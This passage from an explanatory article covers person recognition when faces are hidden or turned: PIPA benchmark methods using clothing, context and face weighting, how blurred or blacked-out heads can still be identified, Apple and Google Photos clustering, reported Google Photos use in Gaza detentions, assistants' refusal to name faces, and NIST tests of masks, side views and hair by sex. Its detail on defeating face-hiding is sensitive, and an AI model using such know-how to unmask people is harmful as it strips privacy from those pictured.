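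The errors were also spread unevenly across individuals. On the Original split, naeil2 recognised 185 of the 581 people every time and never recognised one. On the Day split, it recognised 11 of 199 every time and never recognised 12. The paper does not describe those 12 people. Its examples of typical failures on the Original split include babies, children and people in uniform clothing, but it gives no rates for these groups.

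### How much weight to give the face

Simply joining DeepID2+'s numbers to naeil's gave worse results on the validation set's Day split than using DeepID2+ alone. The joined list was right 51.02% of the time, compared with 60.46% for DeepID2+ alone and 49.21% for naeil alone. Naeil consists of 69,632 numbers and DeepID2+ of 1,024, so a classifier that adds up evidence from all of them relies mostly on hair, coats and scenery, which have mostly changed in the Day split.

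Oh and colleagues therefore scaled both lists to length 1 and multiplied the face list by a weight λ before joining them:

combined list = [ naeil / ‖naeil‖ , λ × face / ‖face‖ ]

The classifier is linear, so it compares two photographs by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. The weight then appears twice:

similarity = similarity of the other cues + λ² × similarity of the faces

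In this invented example, the probe image shows Anna in a new coat. The database has a picture of her from another day and one of Dina, who owns a similar coat.

| Labelled photograph | Other cues | Face | Total at λ = 0.6 | Total at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, in her old coat | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 2.00 |
| Dina, in a coat like Anna's new one | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.15 |

At the lower weight the system picks Dina, and at the higher weight it picks Anna. If the probe image showed the back of Anna's head, DeepID2+ would supply only zeros, so the face term would be zero and the system would pick Dina at any weight.

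The researchers tried face weights from 0 to 3 on the validation set. The best were 0.60 for the Original split, 1.05 for Album, 1.00 for Time and 1.50 for Day. The weight is squared, so 0.60 makes the face count for about a third as much as everything else combined, while 1.50 makes it count for more than twice as much. A heavy face weight makes too little use of the clothes when they are the same in both halves, while a light one relies on them too much when they differ. With its best weight, the combined system reached 70.58% on the validation Day split.

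Naeil2 thus has a different setting for each split, but an album owner does not know in advance how much everybody's appearance will have changed. The researchers recommend a setting of about 1.5 when in doubt, because accuracy hardly changes above that. However, the Day value is based on a validation split of only 65 people.

### Sex as a cue

Some traits stay the same when a person changes clothes. Oh and colleagues trained networks to predict such traits from the head, using the labels they had added to PIPA. They trained others to predict a similar set from the upper body, using 19,000 images of pedestrians. Adding these networks' internal numbers to those already used for the head and upper body raised accuracy on the validation set's Original split from 85.77% to 90.12%. Of the traits they tried, sex helped most.

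The test set results don't separate the effect of these traits from that of the extra face training. Together they added about 1 point on the Original split (85.71% to 86.78%) and about 4 points on the Day split (42.31% to 46.54%).

A cue like this can raise average accuracy and still concentrate the remaining errors on one group. This is an inference from how the method works; Oh and colleagues did not measure it. In a hypothetical test, 500 unclear probe images show 450 men and 50 women, and the database has equal numbers of each. Without the sex cue, the system gets 60% right, mistakes 20% for somebody of the same sex and mistakes 20% for somebody of the other sex. The cue rules out the cross-sex errors. Of every 20 images that had been matched to the other sex, 12 now go to the right person and 8 to a wrong person of the same sex.

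| Invented example | Accuracy | Wrong matches that name a man | Wrong matches that name a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sex cue | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| With the sex cue | 72% | 126 | 14 |

The total number of errors falls from 200 to 140, but men now receive nine in ten of them, which is more than they received before. This hardly matters in a photo library, but in a search system whose probe images mostly show young men, most of the people falsely matched would be other young men.

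Kumar and colleagues saw part of this pattern in the film test. Their system mostly mistook women for other women and men for other men. They had not trained it on sex, so identity networks evidently learn the trait anyway.

The cue can also be wrong. If the network takes a woman for a man, her score falls relative to that of every man in the database. The commercial products in *Gender Shades* made that mistake most often with darker-skinned women, so such a cue might well harm these women most. Nobody can check this on PIPA because it has no skin tone labels.

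### Blurred and blacked-out heads

If clothes and hair identify people, hiding the face offers only partial protection. The same four researchers tested how much protection it gives in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*. They blurred heads as YouTube blurs faces, or covered them with a black or white box. They used the Original split to represent photographs from the same event and the Day split to represent photographs from different events. This study treats a correct match as a harm because the person was trying not to be found.

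With all heads visible, their system identified 86.4% of the probe images from the same event. It still identified 79.2% when they blurred every head, labelled and unlabelled, and 71.3% when they covered the heads with black boxes. Across different events, it identified 51.1% with heads visible, 36.0% with blurring and 23.9% with black boxes. White boxes hid people's identities about as well as black ones. Blurring hid them least well, partly because the researchers could retrain their networks on blurred heads, and because a blurred patch still shows hair colour and the outline of the head.

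A second network estimated whether two pictures from the same album showed the same person, and the system shared evidence between pictures when a match was reasonably likely. Suppose Carla's friend posts a picnic album and blacks out Carla's head in one picture only. The labelled photographs of her come from another day, when she wore other clothes, so her coat can't be matched to them. But another picnic picture shows the same coat and her face, which matches the labelled photographs. On the test set, such links raised the identification rate for a single blacked-out head across events from 19.6% to 35.0%. When every head was blacked out, few clear faces were left to provide evidence, and the rate was 23.9%.

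So one careless upload can undo the care taken with other photos, and the person pictured often does not control the uploads. The figures also suggest that blacking out someone's head protects them less than keeping labelled pictures from the same event offline. The system recognised people less often from a visible face with labels only from other days (51.1%) than from a blacked-out head with labels from the same event (71.3%), although the first figure comes from the smaller group of people. Even with an average of only 1.25 labels per person, the system was right 56.8% of the time within an event and 31.9% across events when heads were visible.

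The study did not compare groups. The goalkeepers' results in the football test suggest that a black box over the face will do least to hide the identity of whoever is dressed most conspicuously.

### Companions and scene

The people next to Carla are another cue, which doesn't depend on what she is wearing. *A Multi-Level Contextual Model For Person Recognition in Photo Albums* (Li, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) combines appearance with two kinds of context: which people tend to appear in the same photograph, and which photographs seem to belong together. Once the system has grouped pictures from one occasion, it can limit the search to the people who were there. In the results listed by Kumar and colleagues, whose own method uses neither companions nor scene, context raised accuracy from 83.86% to 88.75% on the Original split, but only from 56.40% to 59.35% on the Day split.

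Li, Lin and colleagues (2016), a separate team at the University of Adelaide, measured the two cues one at a time in *Sequential Person Recognition in Photo Albums with a Recurrent Network*. Their network names the people in a photograph one by one. At each step it receives an image of the next person's head and the name it gave the previous person. The person being tested always comes last, after the network has predicted everyone else's name. The full version also receives the whole photograph before it starts.

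| Test accuracy | Original | Album | Time | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 75.43% | 68.31% | 57.19% | 36.37% |
| With companions | 76.73% | 68.85% | 58.57% | 40.39% |
| With companions and scene | 81.75% | 74.21% | 63.73% | 42.75% |

The scene added about 5 points on the first three splits and about 2 on the Day split. Companions added about 1 point or less on the first three and 4 on the Day split. This makes sense, since people go to new places with the same friends. The gain from companions on the Day split is still a little surprising, because Oh and colleagues used a change of company as one sign of a new day.

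Companions can't account for all of those 4 points. On the Day split, accuracy rose by 7.5 points for people pictured with others, but it also rose by 2.5 points for people pictured alone. The difference of about 5 points is a fairer estimate of how much companions help when there are any.

Huang, Xiong and Lin (2018), in *Unifying Identification and Context Learning for Person Recognition*, went further in two ways. PIPER and naeil2 give each cue the same weight in every photograph of a test. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to set the weights for each picture, and multiplied the weights of the two pictures under comparison:

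s(i, j) = Σ w_i^r × w_j^r × s^r(i, j)

s^r is the similarity of region r in pictures i and j, and the two w's are that region's weights in each picture. If Carla's face is out of sight in one picture, its weight there is close to zero, so the face has little effect on the comparison. Their system also sorts the photographs into events while it names the people, so that each guess can correct the other. It reached 67.16% on the Day split, where the best earlier result they knew of was 59.77%. Naeil2 scored higher, at 70.58%, with a better face recogniser and no knowledge of companions.

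All these tests were closed-set, meaning that everyone to be identified was already known to the system, so they could not measure the most worrying error that companions could cause, which is mistaking a stranger for a known person. If Carla is usually with Anna and Ben, a stranger who stands beside them with her back turned is more likely to be identified as Carla.

### Newer models on PIPA

Deeper networks raised the scores but did not close the gap between the splits. Oh and colleagues report that a 2017 system by Liu and colleagues, built on more advanced networks than AlexNet, scored 92.78% on the Original split and 61.73% on the Day split. Oh and colleagues also expected better face recognisers to improve their own results, and the one they used, DeepID2+, is far behind current ones.

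Later figures need careful interpretation because researchers have changed the dataset. *CommuNety* (2020), a system for predicting social groups from photographs, removed images showing the back of the head before training and testing, on the grounds that they do not help recognition. Its results therefore don't apply to people like Carla.

Duan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Person Recognition for Single-Person-in-Photos*, tested transformers, a newer type of neural network, on PIPA. Some photographs were missing from Flickr, and others had changed resolution, so their old head boxes framed the wrong parts of the picture. The team drew new boxes on the remaining photographs. Their system reached 68.46% on this version of the dataset, against 63.48% for the best earlier method. Neither figure is comparable with results from the original dataset.

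East Asian people made up only 12.3% of the instances, so Duan and colleagues also added 9,656 stills from Asian films and television series, which raised the share to 34.7%. On the enlarged dataset, accuracy rose from 62.76% to 69.70% when the system also used links between photographs. These are overall averages, so they don't show whether East Asian people are now recognised as reliably as everyone else. Separate figures for each group would also be hard to interpret, because most of the East Asian people now appear in professionally lit film stills and most of the others in family snapshots.

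## Apple Photos and Google Photos: grouping people whose faces are partly hidden

Clothes identify people much more reliably within a day than across days, so a recognition system that uses them needs a way to tell which photographs were taken on the same occasion. Phones usually store the time and place of each picture, which can be used for this. Apple's 2021 research article on recognising people in its Photos app describes how the company uses this information. Apple introduced the method in iOS 15, that year's iPhone software, and it runs entirely on the owner's device.

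Unlike the PIPA tests, a new photo library has no labels. The app identifies which faces belong to the same person by clustering, or grouping embeddings that lie close together. Ideally each cluster contains the faces of one person, whom the owner can then name. The large clusters become the reference database, which Apple calls a gallery. The app uses them for its People album, search by name and Memories, which are videos it assembles around people, places and trips.

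### How Photos builds a person's album

A neural network first draws boxes around the faces and upper bodies in a picture. The app then pairs each face with a body by comparing the size, position and overlap of the boxes. Two other networks produce an embedding for the face and another for the upper body. When a person's back is turned, the app has only the upper-body embedding.

Apple Photos compares upper bodies only within a "moment", a set of photos it groups by time and location. This avoids much of the problem that led Oh and colleagues to choose a different face weight for each PIPA split.

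Clustering takes two passes. In the first, the app measures how far each new appearance is from the existing clusters. Distance is the reverse of a similarity score, so a small distance means a close resemblance. The calculation depends on what is visible:

- If the app has only a face, it uses the distance to the cluster's average face embedding.
- If it has only an upper body, it uses the body distance.
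- If it has both, and the body distance to a cluster from the same moment is helpful, it uses a weighted sum, α × face distance + β × body distance.

In an invented example, α and β are both 0.5, and the app adds an appearance to a cluster only if the distance is below 0.40. The new picture shows Ben in profile, and another guest, Dan, looks a little like him from the side.

| Cluster | Face distance | Body distance | Distance used at the picnic | Distance used on another day |
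|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Dan | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At the picnic, Ben's shirt brings his distance under the limit. Dan's shirt doesn't help, so the app uses only his face distance, which is too large. If the only earlier pictures came from another day, the profile would match neither man closely enough and would start a new cluster. With a limit of 0.48, it would join Dan's cluster.

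Apple made this pass strict because the app never separates two appearances once it has joined them. This leaves many small clusters, perhaps dozens for someone the owner photographs often. The second pass merges these clusters across moments using faces alone. It repeatedly joins the clusters with the smallest median distance between their members, so a single odd side view has little influence.

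Together, the two passes can identify Carla from behind by linking pictures in the same way as the study of blacked-out heads. The first pass groups her back view with a picnic picture that shows both her coat and her face, and the second joins that cluster to her clusters from other days. But if nobody photographed her face that afternoon, the second pass has no face to compare, so the back view should stay outside her album.

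Mistakes can spread in the same way. If Carla and Dina wear the same team shirt, the first pass may put a photo of Dina's back in Carla's picnic cluster, and the second pass will then add it to Carla's album. The same-moment rule does not prevent this, because teammates wear their shirts at the same time.

Clustering usually runs overnight while the phone charges. For a photograph just taken, the app uses a quicker method. It keeps several typical embeddings of each known person and looks for a small combination of them that reproduces the new embedding. It then picks the person whose embeddings contribute most. Apple found this more accurate than copying the label of the nearest cluster, particularly when clusters were small or when one person had two clusters. The app can also label a person as unknown.

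Finally, a filter removes detections that the networks cannot represent well, including patches that are not faces. Apple says that without the filter, these detections would build up in the gallery and lower its accuracy. The filter also leaves some real people out of their albums. If it did so more often for one group, a test of the remaining faces would not show the difference.

Apple reports that the system recognises people in extreme poses, with accessories and with hidden faces, and can match people whose faces are not visible at all. As support, Apple gives example pictures but no accuracy rate for these cases. The article describes the 2021 software, and later versions of Photos may work differently.

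### Apple's tests across groups

Apple wanted the feature to work equally well for people of any skin colour, age or gender. It paid people around the world to contribute pictures, aiming for a range of ages, genders and ethnicities, and kept checking its data for imbalances. During training it altered the images at random, for example by blurring them, changing their colours or cutting out patches. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, its engineers also drew masks on faces, using textures from clothing and other materials. This taught the network to rely more on the uncovered part of a face, and Apple reports no loss of accuracy on faces without masks.

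The engineers also changed the network's training so that faces it could already tell apart easily counted for less and difficult ones for more. A chart in the article compares accuracy on the best and worst subgroups of a large, varied dataset under several training methods. Apple concludes that its final method raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between those subgroups, but does not give the size of the gap or identify the worst subgroup in the text.

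This is more than the developers of PIPER and naeil2 reported, but it covers only the face network. The article describes no comparable test of the upper-body network, which the system depends on to recognise people whose faces are hidden. It also doesn't test the finished albums, which depend on the distance limits, the filter and the clustering as well. To measure bias in what an owner sees, testers would have to count the missing and wrong pictures in each person's album and compare the counts across groups.

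A family library also poses a problem that a worldwide dataset may not, because it contains many relatives, who look alike, and often many children. NIST found that algorithms confuse children more often than they confuse middle-aged adults. The most common errors may therefore be mix-ups between siblings, and how often they happen would depend on the family as well as the algorithm.

The harm is small but not always trivial. If the app rarely recognises a grandmother, searches for her name will miss most photos of her, and she will probably appear less often in Memories. The owner knows her, though, and can correct the album.

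### What Google states, and what one user saw

Google Photos has a similar feature called Face Groups, described in Google's *Face Groups retention policy*. The software turns each face into an embedding, which Google calls a "face model", and groups photographs with very similar faces.

According to Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, Google Photos may also group photographs using characteristics other than faces, such as when the pictures were taken close together in time, or when a person wears the same clothes across photographs and no face is visible. This resembles Apple's rule, though Google does not publish how close in time the pictures have to be or how it weighs clothing against a face. The help pages contain no error rates, either overall or by demographic group.

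In uncertain cases, Google Photos may show users two groups and ask whether they are the same person, with "Not sure" as a possible answer. Users can remove a wrong photograph from a group or change its label, but they cannot undo a merger of two groups. Only the account holder has these controls. Google deletes the face models if the account holder turns the feature off or leaves the account inactive for more than two years, but other people in the photographs can do neither.

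Android Authority's *Google confirms Photos can now "facially" recognize you from behind* (June 2023) made public that Google Photos used clothing to group pictures of people. Its reporter had taken many holiday pictures of her husband from behind, and the app had never recognised a person in them. Many now appeared under his name, including some uploaded years earlier. Google said it had improved its models to group people better "based on clothing and other visual cues" across photographs from a similar period.

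Google confirmed nothing else, and the other details come from the reporter's own photo library. She estimated that the app had correctly recognised about 80–85% of her husband's pictures from behind and with part of his face showing. The app had also added tags to many photographs of people in masks from 2021 and 2022, so she inferred that its recognition of partial faces had improved. In its quoted reply, Google mentions neither masks nor partial faces. The new tags appeared with the notice "face available to add", which she took as a sign that these matches were less certain.

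Her examples of failures fit the clothing explanation. The app found nobody in a close side view but identified her husband in a wider shot of the same scene, where more of his clothing was probably visible. Clothing was not always enough, however. In two photographs taken in the same place within a minute of each other, the app detected a person in both but named him correctly in only one.

The 80–85% figure is one person's estimate for one man, who is probably among the people most often photographed in that library. It measures only the share of his pictures that the app found, so it would not be lower if the app had wrongly added a stranger in a similar jacket to his group.

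### Google Photos and Corsight in Gaza

In March 2024, the *New York Times* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Google Photos to identify people in Gaza. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, the programme began as a search for the hostages Hamas took on October 7, 2023. After the ground offensive started, the military increasingly used it to find people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups. It combined Google Photos with software from Corsight, an Israeli company whose products also feature in British police tests. Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* adds that intelligence officers compared reconnaissance images with a database of Palestinians who allegedly had ties to Hamas, apparently without working directly with Google.

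Three security officials gave the newspaper this information and said they considered the programme a misuse of time and resources. The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024) reports one anonymous official's view that Google Photos worked better than any of the alternatives. A later legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, cites the newspaper's description of the system picking faces out of crowds and "grainy drone footage".

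The official's judgement is plausible, but no published test supports it. Google Photos has to handle family snapshots, in which people turn away or stand half behind someone else, so it should work better on poor images than software built for passport-style portraits. But it is much easier for an intelligence officer to see that a program has returned a match for a partly hidden face than to tell whether the match is right. A program may therefore seem better just because it returns more matches.

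At least some of the matches were wrong. Israeli soldiers arrested the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha after a face recognition match, and he says that they beat him. The military later released him without charge, and soldiers told him that the arrest was a "mistake". The Intercept does not specify whether Google Photos or Corsight produced the match, or what image it came from, so the case can't be used as an example of an error caused by a partly hidden face.

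Later accounts are consistent with this. The Lieber Institute cites a United Nations report that displaced people had to undergo what looked like face scans at a checkpoint in November 2023. It also cites whistleblowers who said the system had flagged civilians as wanted militants, leading to wrongful arrests. The OECD's incident monitor entry *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* (2024) classes the programme as an AI incident that directly harmed people, but it relies on press coverage and so does not independently confirm the reports. These accounts make it likely that the system misidentified several people. They do not establish an error rate, which would require the number of people scanned and the outcome of each match.

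The Intercept asked Google how this use fitted its rules, which forbid using Photos to promote activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people". A spokesperson declined to answer, but said that Photos is a free product for organising pictures and "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs".

Google Photos comes without a list of strangers' names, but users can add names. If somebody uploads labelled portraits of wanted people and then a picture of an unknown man at a checkpoint, the app may group that picture with one of the portraits, giving the user a suggested identity for the man. Any tool that groups faces can be used this way to identify people once its user supplies the reference database.

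### When a photo organiser becomes a means of detention

A wrong match has very different consequences in a family album and in intelligence work. In the album, it puts one cousin's picture in another's group. The owner knows both cousins and, if they notice the error, can correct it with a few taps. An intelligence officer usually knows neither the person in the probe image nor the person in the database, so checking the match means comparing two photographs of strangers, one of which may be blurred or partly hidden. If the match is wrong, the consequences fall on the person misidentified, who can't correct it in the software.

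The proportion of strangers also affects what share of matches are wrong. In a family library, many of the faces belong to people the owner photographs repeatedly, whereas almost nobody who passes through a checkpoint is on the wanted list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people pass through and 200 of them are on the list. The system correctly identifies 90% of the people on the list (its true positive identification rate) and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else (its false positive identification rate). It therefore identifies 180 people correctly and flags about 200 wrongly, so more than half of its matches are wrong.

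A sensible operator would respond by raising the threshold, but the Google help page describes no way for users to do so. They can only turn grouping on or off, merge groups and correct labels. A photo app can accept a few misfiled pictures in return for finding more of the right ones, so a threshold that suits holiday pictures may well be too low for deciding whom to detain.

Google Photos may group people by their clothing when images were taken close together in time, as many surveillance images are. It could therefore put a passer-by dressed like a suspect in the suspect's group even if their faces do not look alike. Tests of the face recogniser would not measure this risk. Google's description of the feature implies that such an error could have happened in Gaza, but none of the accounts described here establishes that it did.

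The consequences of a missed match change too. In the original search for hostages, a missed match could have meant failing to find someone who needed rescue. Lowering the threshold makes sense for that purpose, provided that a wrong match only leads to a closer look. Once the military used the same tool to find suspects, wrong matches could lead to interrogation, so a low threshold was no longer justified.

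The Intercept notes that face recognition has a reputation for being less accurate on non-white faces. NIST's results show that the gap varies greatly between algorithms, and neither the article nor Google's help pages include a test of Google Photos by ethnicity. The Israeli military scanned Palestinians in Gaza, so Palestinians would have borne the false matches even if error rates were equal across ethnic groups. Differences in accuracy by sex and age might still have affected which Palestinians soldiers wrongly detained.

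### AI assistants that are asked for a name

Users sometimes ask general AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini who is in a photograph. These assistants normally have no reference database of labelled faces. They can name somebody only if pictures of that person appeared with a name in their training data, the user supplied the name, or something else in the picture suggests it.

A small test shows how the last of these can go wrong. In July 2025 the blogger Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2025) asked six models to name the notable people in four images. GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic declined to name anyone. The other four, from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, identified Barack Obama. None of the six named Woolf, who is not a public figure.

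The third picture showed Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg with his wife, Priscilla Chan. Mistral's model identified her as Sheryl Sandberg, a former senior executive at Meta. Woolf points out that Sandberg looks nothing like Chan but appears in many photographs with Zuckerberg. The model had apparently inferred Chan's identity from Zuckerberg's presence, and photo apps could make the same error when they use companions to identify someone.

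The fourth image was a poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film. Meta's model suggested actors from an earlier version, and Mistral's listed five names for four people, mostly from earlier casts. Alibaba's named the characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named all four actors in the right order, although the poster came out after its training data ended. The studio had announced the cast a year before, so Gemini may have combined that information with details in the image. The test can't distinguish recognition of the faces from a good guess based on the film.

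After testing more images, Woolf informally estimated Gemini's accuracy with public figures at over 90%. Google has since replaced that model, and the test did not compare turned faces with frontal ones. When less of the face is visible, a model has to rely more on the people nearby and the setting, so errors like the one with Sandberg would probably become more common.

In July 2023, Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that OpenAI was holding back face recognition in ChatGPT, partly because some jurisdictions require consent for the use of biometric data. Its model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. A year later, Willison (2024) quoted Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind". If the user named someone, Claude could discuss that person but not confirm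 that they were the person in the picture.

Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Vision*, has a simpler rule. Claude "cannot be used to name people in images" and refuses to do so. The guide does not mention captions or name badges. As written, the rule appears to stop Claude from naming someone whose badge reads "Dr Anna Weber", even though reading a badge needs no face recognition, but Anthropic may not intend this. Anthropic's guidance on using Claude as an agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, also forbids people to have it use facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites, which rules out an obvious way round the refusal.

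OpenAI published its most specific figures in April 2025 in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' safety tests. It had trained both models to refuse requests to identify a person from an image, and in tests they refused every ordinary request. When testers tried to trick them, o3 refused 95% of the time and o4-mini 88%, compared with 77% for the older o1, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from service.

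More recent documents are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how safely the model responds to disallowed requests that combine text and images, but the text of its vision section does not mention naming people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, from medical scans to rotated text, but identifying people is not one of them. It also gives no guidance on captions or on whether ChatGPT may read out a name badge.

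None of these documents gives results by sex, age or skin tone for naming people. The o3 and o4-mini scores are broken down only into ordinary and adversarial requests, and Anthropic's guide has no test results on this. A refusal rate alone would show only part of any bias. If a model refuses 95% of adversarial requests, the remaining 5% could be spread evenly across groups or concentrated on one, and the names it gives could be right for some groups and wrong for others. To find out, testers would have to record who was in each picture, whether the model gave a name, and whose name it gave.

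## Masks, hairstyles and side views: does hiding part of the face widen the gap between groups?

Neither Apple nor Google publishes error rates by group for partly hidden faces. Laboratories have tested masks, side views, hair and poor images separately, and some of those tests compare groups. To find out whether hiding part of the face widens a gap, testers have to measure error rates for the same groups with the face clear and with it partly hidden.

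The gap between groups can be measured as a ratio or as a difference, and masks can narrow one while widening the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that masks raise the false non-match rate from 0.3% to 5% in group A and from 0.6% to 7% in group B. The ratio of B's rate to A's falls from 2 to 1.4, but the difference grows from 0.3 to 2 percentage points. The difference describes the harm better, because at an airport gate it means B would have 20 more failures than A per thousand travellers, up from 3.

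### Masks

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reports NIST's largest test of masks. The researchers digitally drew masks on photographs of travellers entering the United States and compared these with portraits from visa and immigration applications. The test used 6.2 million photographs and 152 verification algorithms. Developers submitted 65 of the algorithms after mid-March 2020, when they could have started adapting their software to masks.

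At a threshold that accepted no more than one impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked travellers. With the largest mask, which hid about 70% of the face but left the eyes and forehead visible, they failed to match about 5%. Some other algorithms that failed to match fewer than 1% of unmasked travellers failed with 10% to 40% of masked ones. A traveller whom the gate rejects can usually try again and look straight into the camera, but this doesn't help if the algorithm cannot handle masks.

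The same team's July report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, covered 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. Even the best of them had error rates between 5% and 50%, according to Help Net Security's *How well do face recognition algorithms identify people wearing masks?* By November, the median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25% lower among newer algorithms, and some developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of 10. The best results with masks were about as good as the best results without masks in mid-2017.

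The more of the nose a mask covered, the more errors it caused. For the median newer algorithm, false non-matches rose about 6-fold with a mask below the nose, 20-fold with one in the usual position and 30-fold with one that reached almost to the eyes. Masks as wide as the face caused about 1.5 times as many false non-matches as rounder ones of the N95 type. Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with light blue and white ones, for reasons that Ngan and colleagues could not explain. NIST had already found that the older algorithms had lower error rates with round masks, and higher error rates with black masks than with surgical blue ones.

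The effect on false matches depends on whether one or both of the images show a mask. At the same threshold, most algorithms made slightly fewer false matches than with uncovered faces when only the probe image showed a mask, but 10 to 100 times as many when both images did. A system set to accept one impostor in 100,000 would then accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. This is plausibly because two masked strangers have the mask in common and show less of what distinguishes them. Algorithms from the companies Idemia and Pensees had roughly the same false match rate for every combination of masked and uncovered faces. Ngan and colleagues suggest that software could achieve this by detecting masks and comparing only the area around the eyes whenever either person wears one.

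The testers postponed results by demographic group until developers had submitted algorithms that handled masks better, so the test does not show whether masks widen the gap. There are two reasons to suspect they might.

False match rates already differ greatly between groups on clear faces. Suppose masks on both faces multiply every group's rate by the same factor, somewhere between 10 and 100. A group with a rate of one in 10,000 without masks would then have a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The ratio between groups would stay the same, but most of the additional false matches would fall on the groups that already had the most.

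The second reason is that a camera with automatic exposure may respond to a white mask by making the rest of the picture darker, including the skin around the eyes. Underexposure is a particular problem for dark skin, so white masks might cause more errors for darker-skinned people. NIST's test could not detect this because its software added the masks after the camera had taken the picture.

### Side views

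NIST tests side views by comparing profile photographs, with the head turned 90 degrees, against a database of frontal mugshots. Its test data include 200,000 side-view images (NIST, 2020).

In 2019 NIST reported that a few algorithms could match side views to frontal portraits almost as accurately as the best algorithms of about 2010 could match frontal portraits to each other. It called recognition across a 90-degree turn a "long-sought milestone".

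Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* describes how the company's algorithm came first in most of the profile categories in the 2020 test. The algorithm still missed 39% of the people who were in the database when the threshold was set to keep the false positive identification rate at 0.1%. With good frontal portraits and a database of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. The frontal searches were easier partly because they used no threshold, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

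More recent figures are mostly relative. In August 2025 Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* cited one vendor's claim that its new version made 66.6% fewer errors on the 90-degree searches. The error rate could have fallen from 39% to 13%, or from 3% to 1%. ROC (2025), an American vendor, advertises the second-lowest error rate on profile photographs, but under a heading that ranks it only among Western companies.

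NIST's verification test also has a category for faces turned by at least 45 degrees. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026), ROC's updated algorithm came fourth on police portraits but 14th on these turned faces, its lowest placing. A buyer who expects many side views should therefore not rely on an algorithm's frontal ranking.

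Unsuitable pictures can distort the results of a test meant for frontal faces. When NIST (2021) removed some unsuitable pictures from its frontal police photographs, including profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, the miss rate fell for every algorithm. NIST's newer video test deliberately includes people who never face the camera, but it does not cover recognition by body, gait or clothing.

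None of these profile figures is broken down by sex, age, ethnicity or skin tone. A difference between the sexes would not be surprising, because a side view is mostly cheek, jaw and ear, which long hair often covers.

### How much of the face hair covers

To explain why women usually have more false non-matches and more false matches than men, researchers have tested the effect of hair directly, though mostly on nearly frontal portraits. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) found that women no longer had more false non-matches once the men's and women's images showed equal amounts of face.

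Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, extended the experiment. They used about 127,000 police-style portraits of white and African American people from the MORPH dataset and about 117,000 web photographs of Asian celebrities. They used three algorithms to compare the images: ArcFace (widely used in research), one trained on equal numbers of men and women, and a commercial product. Before any adjustment, women had more false non-matches than men in every comparison and more false matches in all but one.

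The researchers equalised the visible face as follows:

1. Software labelled every pixel in each image as face or not face. Skin, eyes, eyebrows, ears, nose and mouth counted as face, while hair, hats, neck and clothes did not.
2. For each position in the image, the researchers calculated how often it showed face in the women's pictures. They blacked out every position where this was the case in fewer than 10% of them, and did so in the men's pictures too. This removed areas that are usually visible only in men, such as the edges around the ears and below the chin.
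3. For each woman's image, they picked the man's image whose visible face area overlapped with hers most closely. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of pixels that showed face in both images by the number that showed face in at least one. If 6,000 pixels show face in both and 7,500 in at least one, the overlap is 0.8.

This left 4,730 images of each sex for white people, 12,383 for African Americans and 16,573 for Asians. In the police-style portraits, women's false non-match rate was now the same as men's or slightly lower. In the celebrity photographs, the gap narrowed but did not close. The researchers plotted their results over a range of thresholds, so no single percentage describes the gap before or after.

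Makeup explained some of the remaining difference. When the researchers also balanced the numbers of images with and without makeup, white women's false non-match rate fell further below men's, and the gap among Asian celebrities narrowed again. The celebrity pictures vary in lighting, pose and quality, so there may be other causes.

ArcFace's training data contained too few women, but that can't be the main reason for the false non-match gap in the police-style portraits, because the algorithms were the same before and after these adjustments. In an earlier experiment, the group had trained algorithms on five different mixes of men and women. A mix with 75% women came closer to equal accuracy than one with equal numbers.

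Camera angle was another possible explanation for the gap, because it depends on a person's height and NIST notes that it affects most algorithms. But earlier work by Albiero's group found that camera angle, expression, makeup and hair over the forehead did not explain the gap, separately or together. The 2021 study got a different result by measuring hair over the whole face.

This is good evidence that covering the face can create a gap between groups, but it does not make the gap harmless. The matching procedure tends to select men whose faces are as covered as women's, and such men are not typical. A woman who arrives at an airport gate with her usual hairstyle still faces the higher error rate. The finding does change how the gap might be reduced. Albiero and colleagues suggest training algorithms to allow for how much of the face is visible, and an operator could also ask everyone to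 move their hair aside.

### Beards, baldness and women's false matches

Women still had a higher false match rate than men when the same amount of the face was visible for both groups. A covered cheek makes it harder to see that two pictures show the same woman, but it does not by itself make two different women look alike, so the false matches need a separate explanation.

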